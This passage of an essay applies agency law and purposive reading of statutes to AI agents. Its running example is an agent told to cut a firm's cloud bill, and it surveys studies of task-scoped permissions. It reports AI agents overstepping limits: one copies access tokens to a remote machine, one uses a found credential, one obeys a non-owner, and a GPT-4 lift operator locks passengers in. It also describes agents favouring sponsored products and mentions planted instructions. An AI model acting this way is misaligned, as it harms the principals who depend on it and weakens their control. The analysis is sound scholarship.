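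DeMott (2014), in *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions*, treats an agent's fiduciary duty to act for the principal's benefit as the benchmark for interpreting instructions. Without the principal's consent, the agent may not exploit a gap or an arguable ambiguity in the instructions to serve itself or a third party. According to the Restatement's comments, a principal who couldn't rely on this duty would have to define the agent's authority in more detail.

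DeMott also considers whether an agent may depart from the principal's literal instructions. Sometimes it should. An agent told to delete everything in a folder called "test" ought to stop if it finds the live system's settings there. The case is harder when an agent knows its principal's preference, thinks it misguided and sees no money at stake. An AI agent will often be in this position, for instance when the firm has asked it to leave a machine alone for no apparent reason. Under section 2.02, the principal's meaning governs when the agent knows it, so the agent should leave the machine alone and tell the principal about the preference's drawbacks. An agent that does less than instructed can usually finish the job later, but it may not be able to undo anything extra it does.

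### Acts to presume unauthorised

A reasonable agent should assume it lacks authority for acts that principals very rarely want. Crimes are the clearest example. An agent's duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions, and Riedl and Desai point out that a principal's authority never overrides the law.

An agent should also hesitate before an act that has serious legal effects of its own. Open Casebook adapts a Restatement illustration in which Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign an ordinary purchase agreement, because buying the books requires one. But if the seller is Paul's enemy from school and adds a clause sending any claim about the old bullying to private arbitration, Adam has no authority to agree to it, because Paul's right to a trial has nothing to do with buying books. Open Casebook compares this with *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018),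 where a lawyer who handled tax and estate planning had signed a hospital admission form that contained an arbitration agreement. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so. An AI agent that clicks "I agree" on a supplier's terms may also be accepting an arbitration clause without authority.

Loyalty rules out acts that benefit the agent or an outsider at the principal's expense. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who receives $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, buys them for $9,000 and keeps the difference.

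Kolt explains that an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. Many AI agents routinely start helper agents. A user who knows this when choosing such a product has probably consented to helpers that work inside the same account under the same limits, but not to the agent hiring a stranger online.

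A principal can overcome most of these presumptions by giving express permission, though no permission makes a crime lawful.

### Two recruiters

Two American cases about recruiting workers show how much depends on the evidence. In *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio, Inc* (1999), migrant workers sued a chicken-processing plant in the US District Court for the Western District of Texas. According to Cohen's summary of the case, the plant's human resources director had approached an agency, America's Tempcorps, which recruited people in Texas to work in Ohio. The workers later complained about their housing, among other things. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revolt over conditions at poultry plants* reports that the company denied responsibility for the housing and for promises its recruiter allegedly made in Texas.

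The court decided against Case Farms on this point. The plant had authorised Tempcorps to recruit, which included implied authority to do what recruiting normally involves. It is hard to persuade people in Texas to take a job in Ohio without discussing how they will get there and where they will live. Riedl and Desai cite the case for the rule that implied authority is part of an agent's actual authority.

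The recruiter in *Reyes, Daniel v. Remington Hybrid* (2007) made similar promises, and the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result. Braulio Zarate recruited two families in Texas to work in a seed company's cornfields in Indiana. He promised them free housing and six to eight weeks of work, at 72 to 84 hours a week. They got dilapidated rooms and about 20 hours a week for five weeks. The court accepted that an agent has implied authority for arrangements that are "normal for implementing the task at hand". But the seed company's contract with Zarate denied him any power to promise housing. The workers had not argued that free housing was necessary, or that guaranteed hours were even common in farm recruiting. (The company still had to answer under federal employment law for what happened in its fields.)

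Housing was incidental to recruitment in one case but not in the other, so the word "recruit" alone could not have settled the matter. The contract counted as a manifestation, and it excluded what custom might otherwise have implied. For the same reason, a principal who is worried about a particular action can rule it out in a sentence, as the firm with the cloud bill could have done by writing "do not touch the backups".

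### Four ways to cut the cloud bill

The firm wrote no such sentence. It told its agent to cut the bill from $50,000 to $40,000 and gave it an administrator's login to one account. Four of the agent's five options are worth taking through the questions. (The $300,000 commitment depends more on how far the firm's purpose reaches.)

The agent may shrink the idle machine. Nobody mentioned machine sizes, but moving to a smaller size is an ordinary way to cut a cloud bill, much as buying petrol is an ordinary part of driving a package across the country. A mistake would do little harm, because an administrator can change the size back. A reasonable engineer would quickly check what the machine is for, then go ahead without asking. The check is needed because some machines are idle on purpose. A standby server does almost nothing until the main one fails, and a machine that produces the annual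 accounts may sit unused for eleven months. If the agent finds something like this in the label or the usage history, it no longer has authority to shrink the machine. It should also ask first if the change would interrupt a service that customers use.

The agent is not authorised to delete the other team's disks. Unattached disks are a standard place to look for savings, so custom gives the agent some support. But a careful engineer would find the owner first, since a disk that no machine is using may still hold the only copy of something. The person who gave the instruction may also lack authority over that team's data, and people can't delegate authority they don't have. The answer would change if that person ran both teams, if the owners had marked the disks for deletion, or if the firm had a known rule allowing deletion of unattached disks after ninety days' warning and that period had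 passed. The agent can still work out what each disk costs and send the owners a list, which is surely incidental to cutting the bill.

The agent also may not use the credential it found. The firm chose to give it a login to one account, which is evidence of where the firm wanted it to work, even though the second account's machines appear on the same bill and so seem to fall within the goal. The credential shows only that somebody gave access to someone else. If the instruction had been to cut costs in every account on the bill, the agent would have had authority to look for savings in the second account too. Even then it should have asked for its own login, because using the found credential would record its actions under another user's name. If the firm had told the agent to run a particular script that normally read that file, using the credential would have been part of running the script,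 but only for what the script does.

Switching off the backups was hard to exclude under Marshall's test because it plainly lowers the bill. It is easier to exclude under agency law, since the third question is about what this firm would want. No reasonable engineer would think that a firm asking for a smaller bill wants to lose the ability to restore its data. The firm's failure to mention backups is poor evidence of permission, because people seldom forbid things they assume nobody would do.

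Whether a change to backups is authorised also depends on how precisely one describes it. If the firm keeps two identical sets of backups and its written policy requires only one, stopping the duplicate is much like shrinking the idle machine. Cutting backup retention from ninety days to thirty is doubtful, and the agent should ask first, because someone may have chosen ninety to satisfy a contract or a regulator.

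### Carrying the test over to software

Riedl and Desai see implied authority as the law's answer to what computer scientists call an incomplete objective, a goal that fails to rule out some bad ways of reaching it. Computer scientists address this problem through value alignment, which means making a system act in accordance with its users' values. Developers usually train a language model on sample requests with preferred answers, then adjust it using scores that people or another model give its replies. Riedl and Desai think this training makes models better at inferring what the user left out of a request.

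Their delivery errand shows what such an inference involves. The principal had set a $100 limit and a 10 a.m. deadline, so the choice of carrier was incidental. The agent had notice of the recent trouble with the post, without which the extra $20 for UPS would be harder to justify. If every service able to deliver by 10 a.m. cost $150, the two instructions would conflict, and the agent would have to ask which mattered more.

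The comparison with alignment weakens in another example from the same paper, in which a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The user had presumably implied that it should get the best price, but Riedl and Desai point out that after a bird flu outbreak, an agent has to weigh a high price against failing to get a staple food. Developers have largely settled on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and paying $31.43 for eggs doesn't clearly violate any of these values. They describe how a model should treat people in general, whereas implied authority depends on what a particular principal wanted from a particular errand. Alignment training can make a model better at judging this, but the evidence still has to come from the grant and the circumstances.

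Kolt doubts that instructions can eliminate an agent's discretion. He cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that fiduciaries can use a power for more purposes than they are permitted to. More instructions narrow this gap but don't close it, so Kolt describes authority as a continuing process of interpretation and exchange. As one remedy, he considers training "humble" agents that remain uncertain about what their principals want and so ask more often.

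Kolt is less hopeful about incentives, monitoring and punishment, the usual ways of controlling an agent's discretion. Bonuses and fines work on people because people want money, which AI agents don't by default. Training one to care about its own resources would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. He adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which better incentives would not fix. The agent that copied access tokens to a remote machine doesn't quite fit the description of either a self-interested agent or an incompetent one. It was skilled enough to restart the job, and nothing suggests that it wanted anything for itself. It went wrong on the third question, about what its principal would have wanted.

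Monitoring is hard because AI agents can work faster than people can follow, and because it is somewhat circular to ask people to supervise systems meant to outperform them. Other AI systems can do the monitoring, but Kolt warns that they have the same weaknesses. Punishment is also difficult because an AI agent has no savings or career to lose. A principal can still revoke the agent's authority, although Kolt thinks that could be damaging where a lot depends on the agent, or impractical if the agent resisted. For the firm with the cloud bill, revocation is the traditional remedy that carries over best, because an administrator can withdraw a login within a minute once somebody notices the problem.

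### Whether the objections defeat the standard

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the comparison with human agents is misleading, because AI agents fit neither the relationship that agency law assumes nor the duties and penalties that come with it. For example, software does not agree to serve, as a legal agent does. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the paper, also rejects the idea that an AI agent could be a subagent of the company that provides it. A subagent must be personally liable and must put the principal's interests above those of whoever appointed it, but software has nothing to pay damages with and follows its developer's instructions over its user's. The draft concludes that the company would have to be the agent, with full responsibility for what the software does.

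These are good reasons to deny that an AI agent owes anyone a legal duty, and they bear on who should pay for the damage. They do not affect whether the firm's instruction covered deleting the disks. That depends on the instruction and the circumstances, not on whether an employee, a contractor or a program deletes them.

Cheong and colleagues also argue that liability can't deter something with no assets, reputation or freedom. This weakens enforcement, and it also makes a standard as loose as "reasonably understands" riskier. The law can use that standard for human agents partly because they bear some of the consequences of guessing wrong. A courier who overspends, for example, may have to pay the difference, so a courier in doubt has a reason to be careful. An AI agent bears no such consequences, so a principal should leave less to its judgement than to an equally able person's, especially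 when an action is hard to undo.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also separate the standard from its enforcement. They treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and oppose applying it directly to software. They look for ways to meet the specification in software, such as through the interfaces that programs use to interact. A shop's interface can block an order for a thousand pizzas, even if the agent thought its user wanted them. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than the way the law disciplines human agents. But an interface blocks only what its designers thought to exclude, so the agent still needs judgement about everything else.

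Cheong and colleagues cite an incident in which someone other than an agent's owner asked the agent to do something with the owner's files. The agent recognised that it should consult the owner first, but complied anyway. Because the agent had already reached the right answer, a control that blocked the action until the owner replied would have helped, whereas a clearer standard would not.

Cheong and colleagues' point about care does affect the standard itself. Section 2.02 relies on a reasonable person in the agent's position, and they say no professional baseline exists for AI agents. If the baseline were what AI agents typically do, a common fault such as borrowing credentials could look reasonable. It makes more sense to compare the agent with a competent person doing the same job with the same information. For the cloud bill, that person is an experienced engineer who has read the labels.

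The most damaging objection is that agency law starts with one principal and one agent, whereas a model's trainer, the platform that hosts it, the developer of the product and the user all shape what an AI agent does. The test refers to "the principal's manifestations", and it is not obvious whose those are when several parties are involved. A partial answer is to let the user's grant set what the agent may do on the user's behalf, and to let the developer and the platform narrow that grant but never widen it. If the developer forbids deleting disks, the agent should refuse even when the user has agreed to the deletion. If the developer secretly instructs the agent to sign the user up for a partner's service, the user has not authorised the sign-up.

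This rule does not help when a developer influences a choice that the user left open. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent stayed within the user's limit, and the user may never learn about the $425 offer.

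## Reading a grant by its purpose, and where to stop

The cloud agent's remaining option is to sign a three-year, $300,000 spending commitment. This would lower the bill, as the firm asked, and engineers who manage cloud costs sometimes arrange such deals. Whether this agent may sign depends on how broadly to read the firm's purpose. Judges have long faced the same problem with statutes, which legislators also write before the hard cases come up.

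### No vehicles in the park

Purposive interpretation means reading a text in light of what its makers meant it to achieve. In *Heydon's Case* (1584), English judges asked what the law had been before a statute, what "mischief" that law had failed to deal with, what remedy Parliament had chosen, and why. A modern reader does much the same by identifying the problem the text addressed, stating the text's purpose, and then choosing the reading that serves it. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, whose 1958 Harvard teaching materials shaped the American version, added that the reader must not give the words a meaning they will not bear.

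The standard exercise comes from a debate of the same year between H.L.A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, and Lon Fuller of Harvard. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that a general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones. A judge can simply apply the word in the core, but the word alone doesn't settle cases in the penumbra, so the judge has to decide them partly by considering what the rule is for.

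Fuller replied with a case from the core, in which local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the council presumably wanted to protect people from noise and traffic, and a truck on a pedestal causes neither. Fuller concluded that readers rely on purpose even when a word looks plain, and that easy cases seem easy because every likely purpose leads to the same answer.

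The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer later defended the plain reading, under which the truck is a vehicle and the rule forbids it. In his view, a council accepts an occasional silly result in return for a rule that park keepers can apply without debating its aims.

An AI agent is often in the park keeper's position. Suppose a firm tells its agent never to delete anything from the live system, and the agent finds a temporary file that it made itself. Fuller's reasoning suggests that the rule protects the firm's data and doesn't cover temporary files the agent made. That is probably right, but the agent can check with the firm in a minute, and an agent that regularly decides prohibitions don't apply will eventually be wrong about one. Schauer's approach seems better for prohibitions when the principal is available to grant an exception.

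### How general a purpose to state

Reading for purpose can narrow a rule as well as widen it. Fuller showed this with a second example, a rule that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police bring in two men. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright while waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train. The other had settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but was not yet asleep. Only the passenger has broken the rule as written, but if its purpose is to stop people using the station as lodgings, only the man with the pillow has broken it.

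A permission works the same way. If an agent may delete test files older than ninety days and finds one that the finance team opens every week, the purpose of clearing out unused files gives it a good reason to leave that file alone. The agent should also leave an abandoned file that is eighty-nine days old, even though deleting it might serve the same purpose, because the firm presumably picked a number to avoid arguments about such files.

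The result also depends on how generally the reader states the purpose. The firm's reason for wanting a $40,000 bill could be any of these:

- to bring the monthly bill down to $40,000
- to stop paying for things the firm doesn't use
- to make computing cheaper over the next few years
- to improve the firm's finances

If the purpose is only to reach the number, switching off backups serves it as well as anything else. If the purpose is to stop waste, the agent may shrink the idle machine, but it has no reason to change the backups, which the firm uses, or to sign a commitment. If the purpose is cheaper computing over several years, the commitment is a strong candidate. If the agent takes the purpose to be improving the firm's finances, it could justify renegotiating the office lease.

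Stating a purpose narrowly does not always make it safer. The narrowest version on the list leaves out everything else the firm cares about, so it permits switching off the backups. The broadest version forbids this because losing the data would hurt the firm's finances. A more general purpose gives an agent more reasons to act and also more reasons to hold back.

The old question of what mischief an instruction was meant to remedy helps in choosing how general a purpose to give it. If an engineering manager gave the instruction after noticing machines that nobody used, the problem was waste. If the finance director gave it while drawing up a three-year budget, the third version is more likely. Without such evidence, the agent should probably choose the least general purpose that a sensible firm could have had, which here is to stop waste.

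### No purpose at all costs

Textualists hold that judges should follow the meaning an ordinary reader would give the words in context, even when another reading would better serve the law's aims. The US Supreme Court stated their main argument in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987), writing that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs." The case concerned a law that set a minimum prison term for people who committed crimes while on bail. An appeals court had decided that judges could no longer suspend such sentences. Barring suspension would have deterred more crime, but the Supreme Court held that judges still had the power to suspend because Congress had not taken it away.

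A statute is usually a bargain that includes how far to pursue its aim. Legislators who want fewer road deaths still let people drive at 55 miles per hour. A judge who lowers the limit to save more lives advances their aim but overrides their decision about how far to pursue it.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model that pursued a purpose too far. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, played a lift operator bound by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. A passenger had told the model that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this insisted on going to the lobby, the model decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. Told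 later that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there risked more harm than good. The law's purpose was to keep people safe, but nobody who wants a lift operator wants it to imprison passengers.

In practice the two schools overlap. Textualists use context and evident purpose to choose between possible meanings of a word, and most purposivists accept that the words set an outer limit. They disagree mainly when the words are clear but conflict with the purpose. An instruction such as "cut the bill to $40,000" rarely makes clear which means are allowed, so the textualists' warning matters here mostly as a reminder that the firm has other purposes it did not mention.

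### Powers too large to imply

Judges have also limited implied powers by size. When Marshall upheld the national bank, he said creating a corporation was not a "great substantive and independent power" like making war or levying taxes, the kind that cannot be implied only as a means to something else. Chief Justice Roberts used the phrase against Congress in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The law in that case required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. It also made insurers accept sick customers on ordinary terms, so without the requirement healthy people could wait until they fell ill to buy insurance. The requirement was useful, perhaps even necessary, to make the rest of the law work.

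Roberts answered that earlier cases had allowed powers that derived from a listed power and served it. He reasoned that Congress can regulate people already in a market, but that forcing people into the market to regulate them would be a substantial new power. Four dissenting justices agreed that this went too far, though the Court upheld the penalty as a tax. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that Roberts had given judges no way to tell a substantive power from an incidental one.

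Her objection is hard to answer in general, since the national bank was a large undertaking. But the phrase does suggest that an agent can ask whether the principal, if writing a list of powers, would have given this one its own line. A firm listing what an engineer may do would not bother to mention looking up prices, but it probably would mention signing contracts.

The major questions doctrine applies a similar idea to government agencies. An agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly authorised it, and broad wording is not enough. The Supreme Court has held that a law about "safe and healthful working conditions" did not allow a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules during an emergency did not let the Secretary of Education cancel about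 $430 billion of debt.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, and defended the doctrine as common sense with the example of a babysitter. A parent leaving for the weekend hands the babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park, where they spend two days on the rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. The children surely had fun, but Barrett thought it highly doubtful that the parent had agreed to this, because a parent who says that is thinking of ice cream or a film.

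Barrett thought the trip might be reasonable if the parent had left park tickets on the counter or mentioned a $2,000 budget for entertainment, according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. So she did not require the parent to name the trip. In a passage that the blog post *Some Thoughts on Biden v. Nebraska* quotes, she distinguished her approach from a rule meant to discourage Congress from delegating. Her approach was to describe how a well-informed reader would expect Congress to act, which is to decide important subjects itself and leave the details to others.

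### The tariff ruling

The doctrine's largest test came in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 law lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. President Trump relied on it to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the law did not authorise any tariffs.

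Only three of the six justices in the majority applied the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Barrett and Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that Congress would not hand over so much of its taxing power in vague language. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues declined to use the doctrine and reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. The three dissenters accepted the doctrine but thought Congress had been clear enough, or that it should not apply to foreign affairs. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous". Six justices still accept some form of the doctrine, but they disagree about what it is, and the majority's holding does not depend on it.

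The ordinary arguments, which all six accepted, are at least as useful for judging an agent's unlisted action. The law lists nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and contains no reference to tariffs or duties. Kagan counted 99 combinations of its verbs and objects and found that, apart from the one in dispute, none raises revenue. When Congress delegates power over tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually adds limits, such as a 15 per cent cap and a 150-day time limit. In the law's almost fifty years, no earlier President had used it to impose a tariff.

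The government also argued that because the President could ban imports, he could take the milder step of taxing them. The Court replied that a tax differs in kind from a ban. The same reasoning applies to an agent that infers its authority from its administrator's login. Permission to switch a machine off does not imply permission to sign a contract for it, even if the contract would disrupt the firm's services less.

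Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about why the size of a claimed power matters. Gorsuch thinks anyone who claims an extraordinary delegated power must show clear authority for it, and he traced this principle through old agency cases. In *Attwood v. Munnings* (1827), a principal had authorised an agent to manage his affairs generally, but the court held that this did not allow the agent to accept certain debts in the principal's name. In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owner's credit to keep it running, even in a sudden emergency.

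He explained the babysitter example the same way. Rollercoasters are fun, so the word "fun" cannot rule out the trip. Americans object to the trip because the babysitter is using someone else's authority. If one parent had left the children with the other, the same trip might have been fine.

Barrett answered that she had never claimed common sense alone explained all the cases, and that legal conventions and the structure of the Constitution are part of the context. She would accept less obvious signs of permission than Gorsuch would. She also warned that a judge begins to make policy when he or she rejects the most natural reading of a law because Congress ought to make big decisions.

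Gorsuch also defended strictness by arguing that Congress can rarely take back a power that a court has read into a statute, because the President can veto the attempt. This reason only partly applies to AI agents, since a private principal can withdraw an agent's authority. But withdrawing it does not undo a contract the agent has already signed, so the reason still applies to acts that will keep binding the principal.

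### How people read the babysitter's instruction

Barrett's example rests on a claim about what ordinary people understand. Three law professors, Tobia, Walters and Slocum, tested that claim in *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024) by surveying Americans online and analysing 475 responses. In their version, a parent hires a sitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and tells the sitter to use it to make sure the children have fun. Each participant read one of five endings, and in all of them the children had fun. Participants said whether the sitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the sitter's response was from 1 to 7. The researchers later repeated the survey with 445 usable responses.

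| What the sitter did | Called it a violation | Called it a violation (repeat) | Average reasonableness out of 7 (first survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to share | 0% | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played card games and spent nothing | 49% | 30% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a film that only the sitter watched | 89% | 81% | 3.32 |
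| Hired an entertainer with a live alligator | 10% | 21% | 3.12 |

Almost nobody thought the amusement park trip broke the instruction. Most people thought the alligator was a poor idea but didn't break the instruction either, so participants evidently distinguished bad judgement from disobedience. Their judgements about whether an action broke the instruction correlated more strongly with the instruction's literal meaning (0.67) than with its purpose (0.49).

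In *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Josh Blackman had objected that parents would see the trip differently. The repeat survey recorded who had children, and only 7 per cent of the parents who read about the trip called it a violation. Another critic, Ilan Wurman, thought the wording of the question had produced the result, so Tobia and colleagues also asked whether the instruction had "authorized" the trip, and 85 per cent said yes. When they asked whether an ordinary person would understand the instruction to allow the trip, the figure fell to 57 per cent.

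That drop suggests Wurman was partly right. The test in agency law is whether the sitter could reasonably believe the parent wanted the trip, and none of these questions quite matches it. The researchers also put the card into the instruction, which may be why so many people thought playing card games violated it. Every participant already knew the weekend had gone well, whereas an agent has to decide before knowing the outcome.

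Even so, the survey suggests that a principal can't rely on others to infer a limit on size. People were strict with a sitter who spent the parent's money on himself but lenient with one who spent far too much of it on the children, so a parent who would mind the trip should mention a budget. Overreach by an AI agent usually resembles the second case.

The same researchers tested whether high stakes make words less clear. In a story philosophers often use, Bob wants to deposit a cheque on Saturday and is sure the bank will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. When little depended on the deposit, 95 per cent of participants agreed that Bob knew the bank would be open, compared with 86 per cent when missing it would leave him and his wife in serious trouble. But the stakes did not affect whether people found the bank's posted opening rule clear.

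This suggests that when a sum is large, the agent should be more certain of what "cut the bill" means before acting, even though the size of the sum does not change the meaning. The agent can get that certainty by asking.

### How models read written principles

He et al. measured how consistently language models interpret such texts. They reworded 56 principles from a 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five openly available models from three developers then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of these, including one that required a reply to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", such disagreement occurred in more than 85 per cent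 of conversations.

The researchers also told the models to read each rule either narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose. They picked out the conversations where these two instructions led to opposite verdicts and checked which verdict a model gave with no instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, though on some rules most of them leaned towards the narrow one. These rules were duties, so reading them broadly demanded more of the models. Reading a permission broadly would instead let a model do more, so this result does not show that models would stretch a grant of authority.

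Telling the models how to interpret a rule helped them agree. He and colleagues wrote twelve interpretive instructions, two for the narrow and broad approaches and ten adapted from the detailed rules that judges use to read statutes, and tested them on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. On all five, the models disagreed most, or nearly the most, when given no instruction. No single instruction was best for every rule, and the number of instructions that improved agreement varied from many to only a few, depending on the rule.

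Rewriting the rules helped more. For this part of the study, one model judged each case twelve times, once under each interpretive instruction, and another model reworded the rule to bring the verdicts together. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of the twelve verdicts that find the reply compliant. H is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly. The rule about minimising threats to humanity originally had an average H of 0.413, about what one dissent in every conversation would produce. Under the new version, the model was to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and the average fell to 0.033, equivalent to one dissent in roughly every twelve conversations.

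The paper acknowledges that agreement on how to read a rule does not make the reading accurate. Another rule was originally a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, and the rewrite made it a duty not to "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who checked the rewritten rules saw no substantial change in meaning. But a reply that says nothing about torture satisfies the new wording and arguably fails the old one, so the rule may be clearer partly because it requires less. A principal who rewrites an instruction until every model interprets it the same way still has to check that it matches what they want.

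The models were also fairly small, and they were judging chat replies against abstract principles. An instruction about a cloud bill is more concrete and may cause less disagreement. Still, a principal who changes the model behind an agent should not assume the new model will interpret the old instruction the same way.

### The three-year commitment

The firm's instruction does not authorise the agent to sign the $300,000 commitment, but the case is closer than the one about backups. Suppose the provider offers 40 per cent off in return for the commitment (an invented figure). The firm would pay about $8,333 a month for computing that now costs about $13,889, saving $200,000 over three years if its usage stayed the same. A reader who thinks the firm wanted cheaper computing over several years could call signing an excellent way to carry out the instruction.

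The same deal could lose the firm a lot of money. If the firm moved to another provider after a year, it would have saved about $67,000 but would still owe $200,000 for computing it no longer used. The agent cannot rule this out by studying the account, because it depends on the firm's plans.

In the tariff case Gorsuch discussed four clues that help judges decide whether a grant clearly covers a large power, and they all count against the agent here:

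- **New use of an old power.** The agent would be using a general instruction to do something it has never done for this firm.
- **Past understanding.** Nobody at the firm has treated an instruction to cut costs as permission to sign contracts.
- **Expertise.** The agent knows about machines and prices, while this decision requires a forecast of the business.
- **Indirect wording.** "Cut the bill" is at best an indirect way to tell someone to promise $300,000.

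The ordinary arguments from the tariff case support the same conclusion. Firms usually grant the power to sign contracts expressly and with a spending limit, much as Congress grants Presidents power over tariffs, so a bare instruction to save money probably doesn't include it. The commitment also differs in kind from the other ways to cut the bill, because it creates a new debt. In that respect the agent resembles the mine manager, who could run the mine but not borrow on the owner's credit. And the sum is large for the task, at thirty times the monthly saving the firm asked for.

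The agent could sign if it had evidence of permission comparable to Barrett's tickets on the counter, such as an approved budget that included a three-year commitment of this size, an instruction from the firm to renew an expiring commitment on the same terms, or a written policy letting whoever manages the account commit up to $500,000. Without such evidence, the agent can compare the offers, calculate how much use the firm would need to break even, and send the figures to someone who is allowed to sign.

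The size limit depends on the principal. A multinational might treat $300,000 as routine, while a small charity might want to approve a $300 expense. An agent therefore can't apply one principal's threshold to another. If its grant doesn't state a threshold, the agent should ask before committing the principal to any spending that will continue after the task ends.

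## Writing authority as a list

A firm that doesn't want to rely on its agent's interpretation of "cut the bill" can list what the agent may do and have ordinary software block everything else. That software runs outside the model, so the limits hold even if the model misunderstands the instruction or a stranger has planted a false instruction in a document the model reads.

The usual guide to what belongs on the list is the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. They wrote that every program should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Wu, Wang and colleagues, *SkillScope*, 2026).

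Firms seldom limited employees' permissions to the task at hand, because employees change tasks many times a day and someone would have had to reissue the permissions each time. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, explains that firms settled for permissions by job role, which give each employee every permission the role might need. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a vendor's study of cloud accounts in which people and programs used only 1 per cent of the permissions they held. Most employees never look for their unused permissions, but an agent trying to get round an error might. Noyan points out that an agent's task, unlike an employee's, arrives as text that software can read, so a program can choose the permissions for each task in a fraction of a second.

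### From switches to policies

The coarsest list switches whole tools on or off. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects. With one common type of access token, the agent can use about 40 tools in every project its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can change things. To summarise the open issues in one project, the agent needs only two tools, both read-only. Switching off the rest would stop it from changing anything, but it could still read all the user's private projects.

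A rule on a tool's arguments gives finer control because it limits what the agent may do with the tool. It might let the agent read only one project, or allow payments only up to $5,000 and only to suppliers on file.

A firm can also put the limits into the credential. GitHub can issue a token that expires after an hour and covers only named projects and permissions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to let an agent buy a flight. The user could put a card number and a budget in the prompt and rely on the model to respect the budget. Or a booking service could store the card and refuse any purchase over the budget.

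A narrow credential soon needs replacing, though. A GitHub user whose agent has summarised the issues may next want it to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Few people will write a new list of permissions for every request, so several recent systems generate the list from the request and have a separate program enforce it.

### Permissions for one task

Noyan built such a system with three layers. Each department has a limit that removes permissions its staff never have. A small language model then reads the task and predicts which of fifteen permissions it needs, such as reading the database or sending email outside the firm. Finally, fixed rules remove risky combinations, and the agent receives the remaining permissions.

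Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks from an invented company and tested it on another 100. Each of the fifteen permissions counted for one, two or three points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Compared with giving every agent all fifteen permissions, the department limits removed 27.9 per cent of the points. Adding the task model raised this to 84.4 per cent. Of the 4.85 points left on an average task, only about half a point was excess.

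The 84.4 per cent figure is generous because it also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that the system would be ready for use if fewer than 10 per cent of tasks lacked a needed permission and, on average, at least 90 per cent of the permissions it granted were needed. No setting met both conditions. When Noyan used a general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to predict the permissions, only 11 per cent of tasks lacked one they needed, compared with 21 per cent for the small model, but Haiku granted nearly twice as much excess authority.

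The rules on combinations removed no permissions while the task model was working. When Noyan took the model away, they blocked 31 per cent of the data department's legitimate tasks. One rule barred an agent from having permission both to read uploaded files and to fetch web pages. Every department could read uploaded files, so the rule took away web access even from tasks that involved no uploaded file. Noyan calculates that enforcing the rules only when an agent tries to use both permissions would have allowed 56 of the 57 tasks they blocked across the company, but did not test this.

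All the task descriptions in the study were also honest. The model chooses permissions based on the task's description, so anyone who can alter the description can probably get more permissions.

### Trident and the blank in the list

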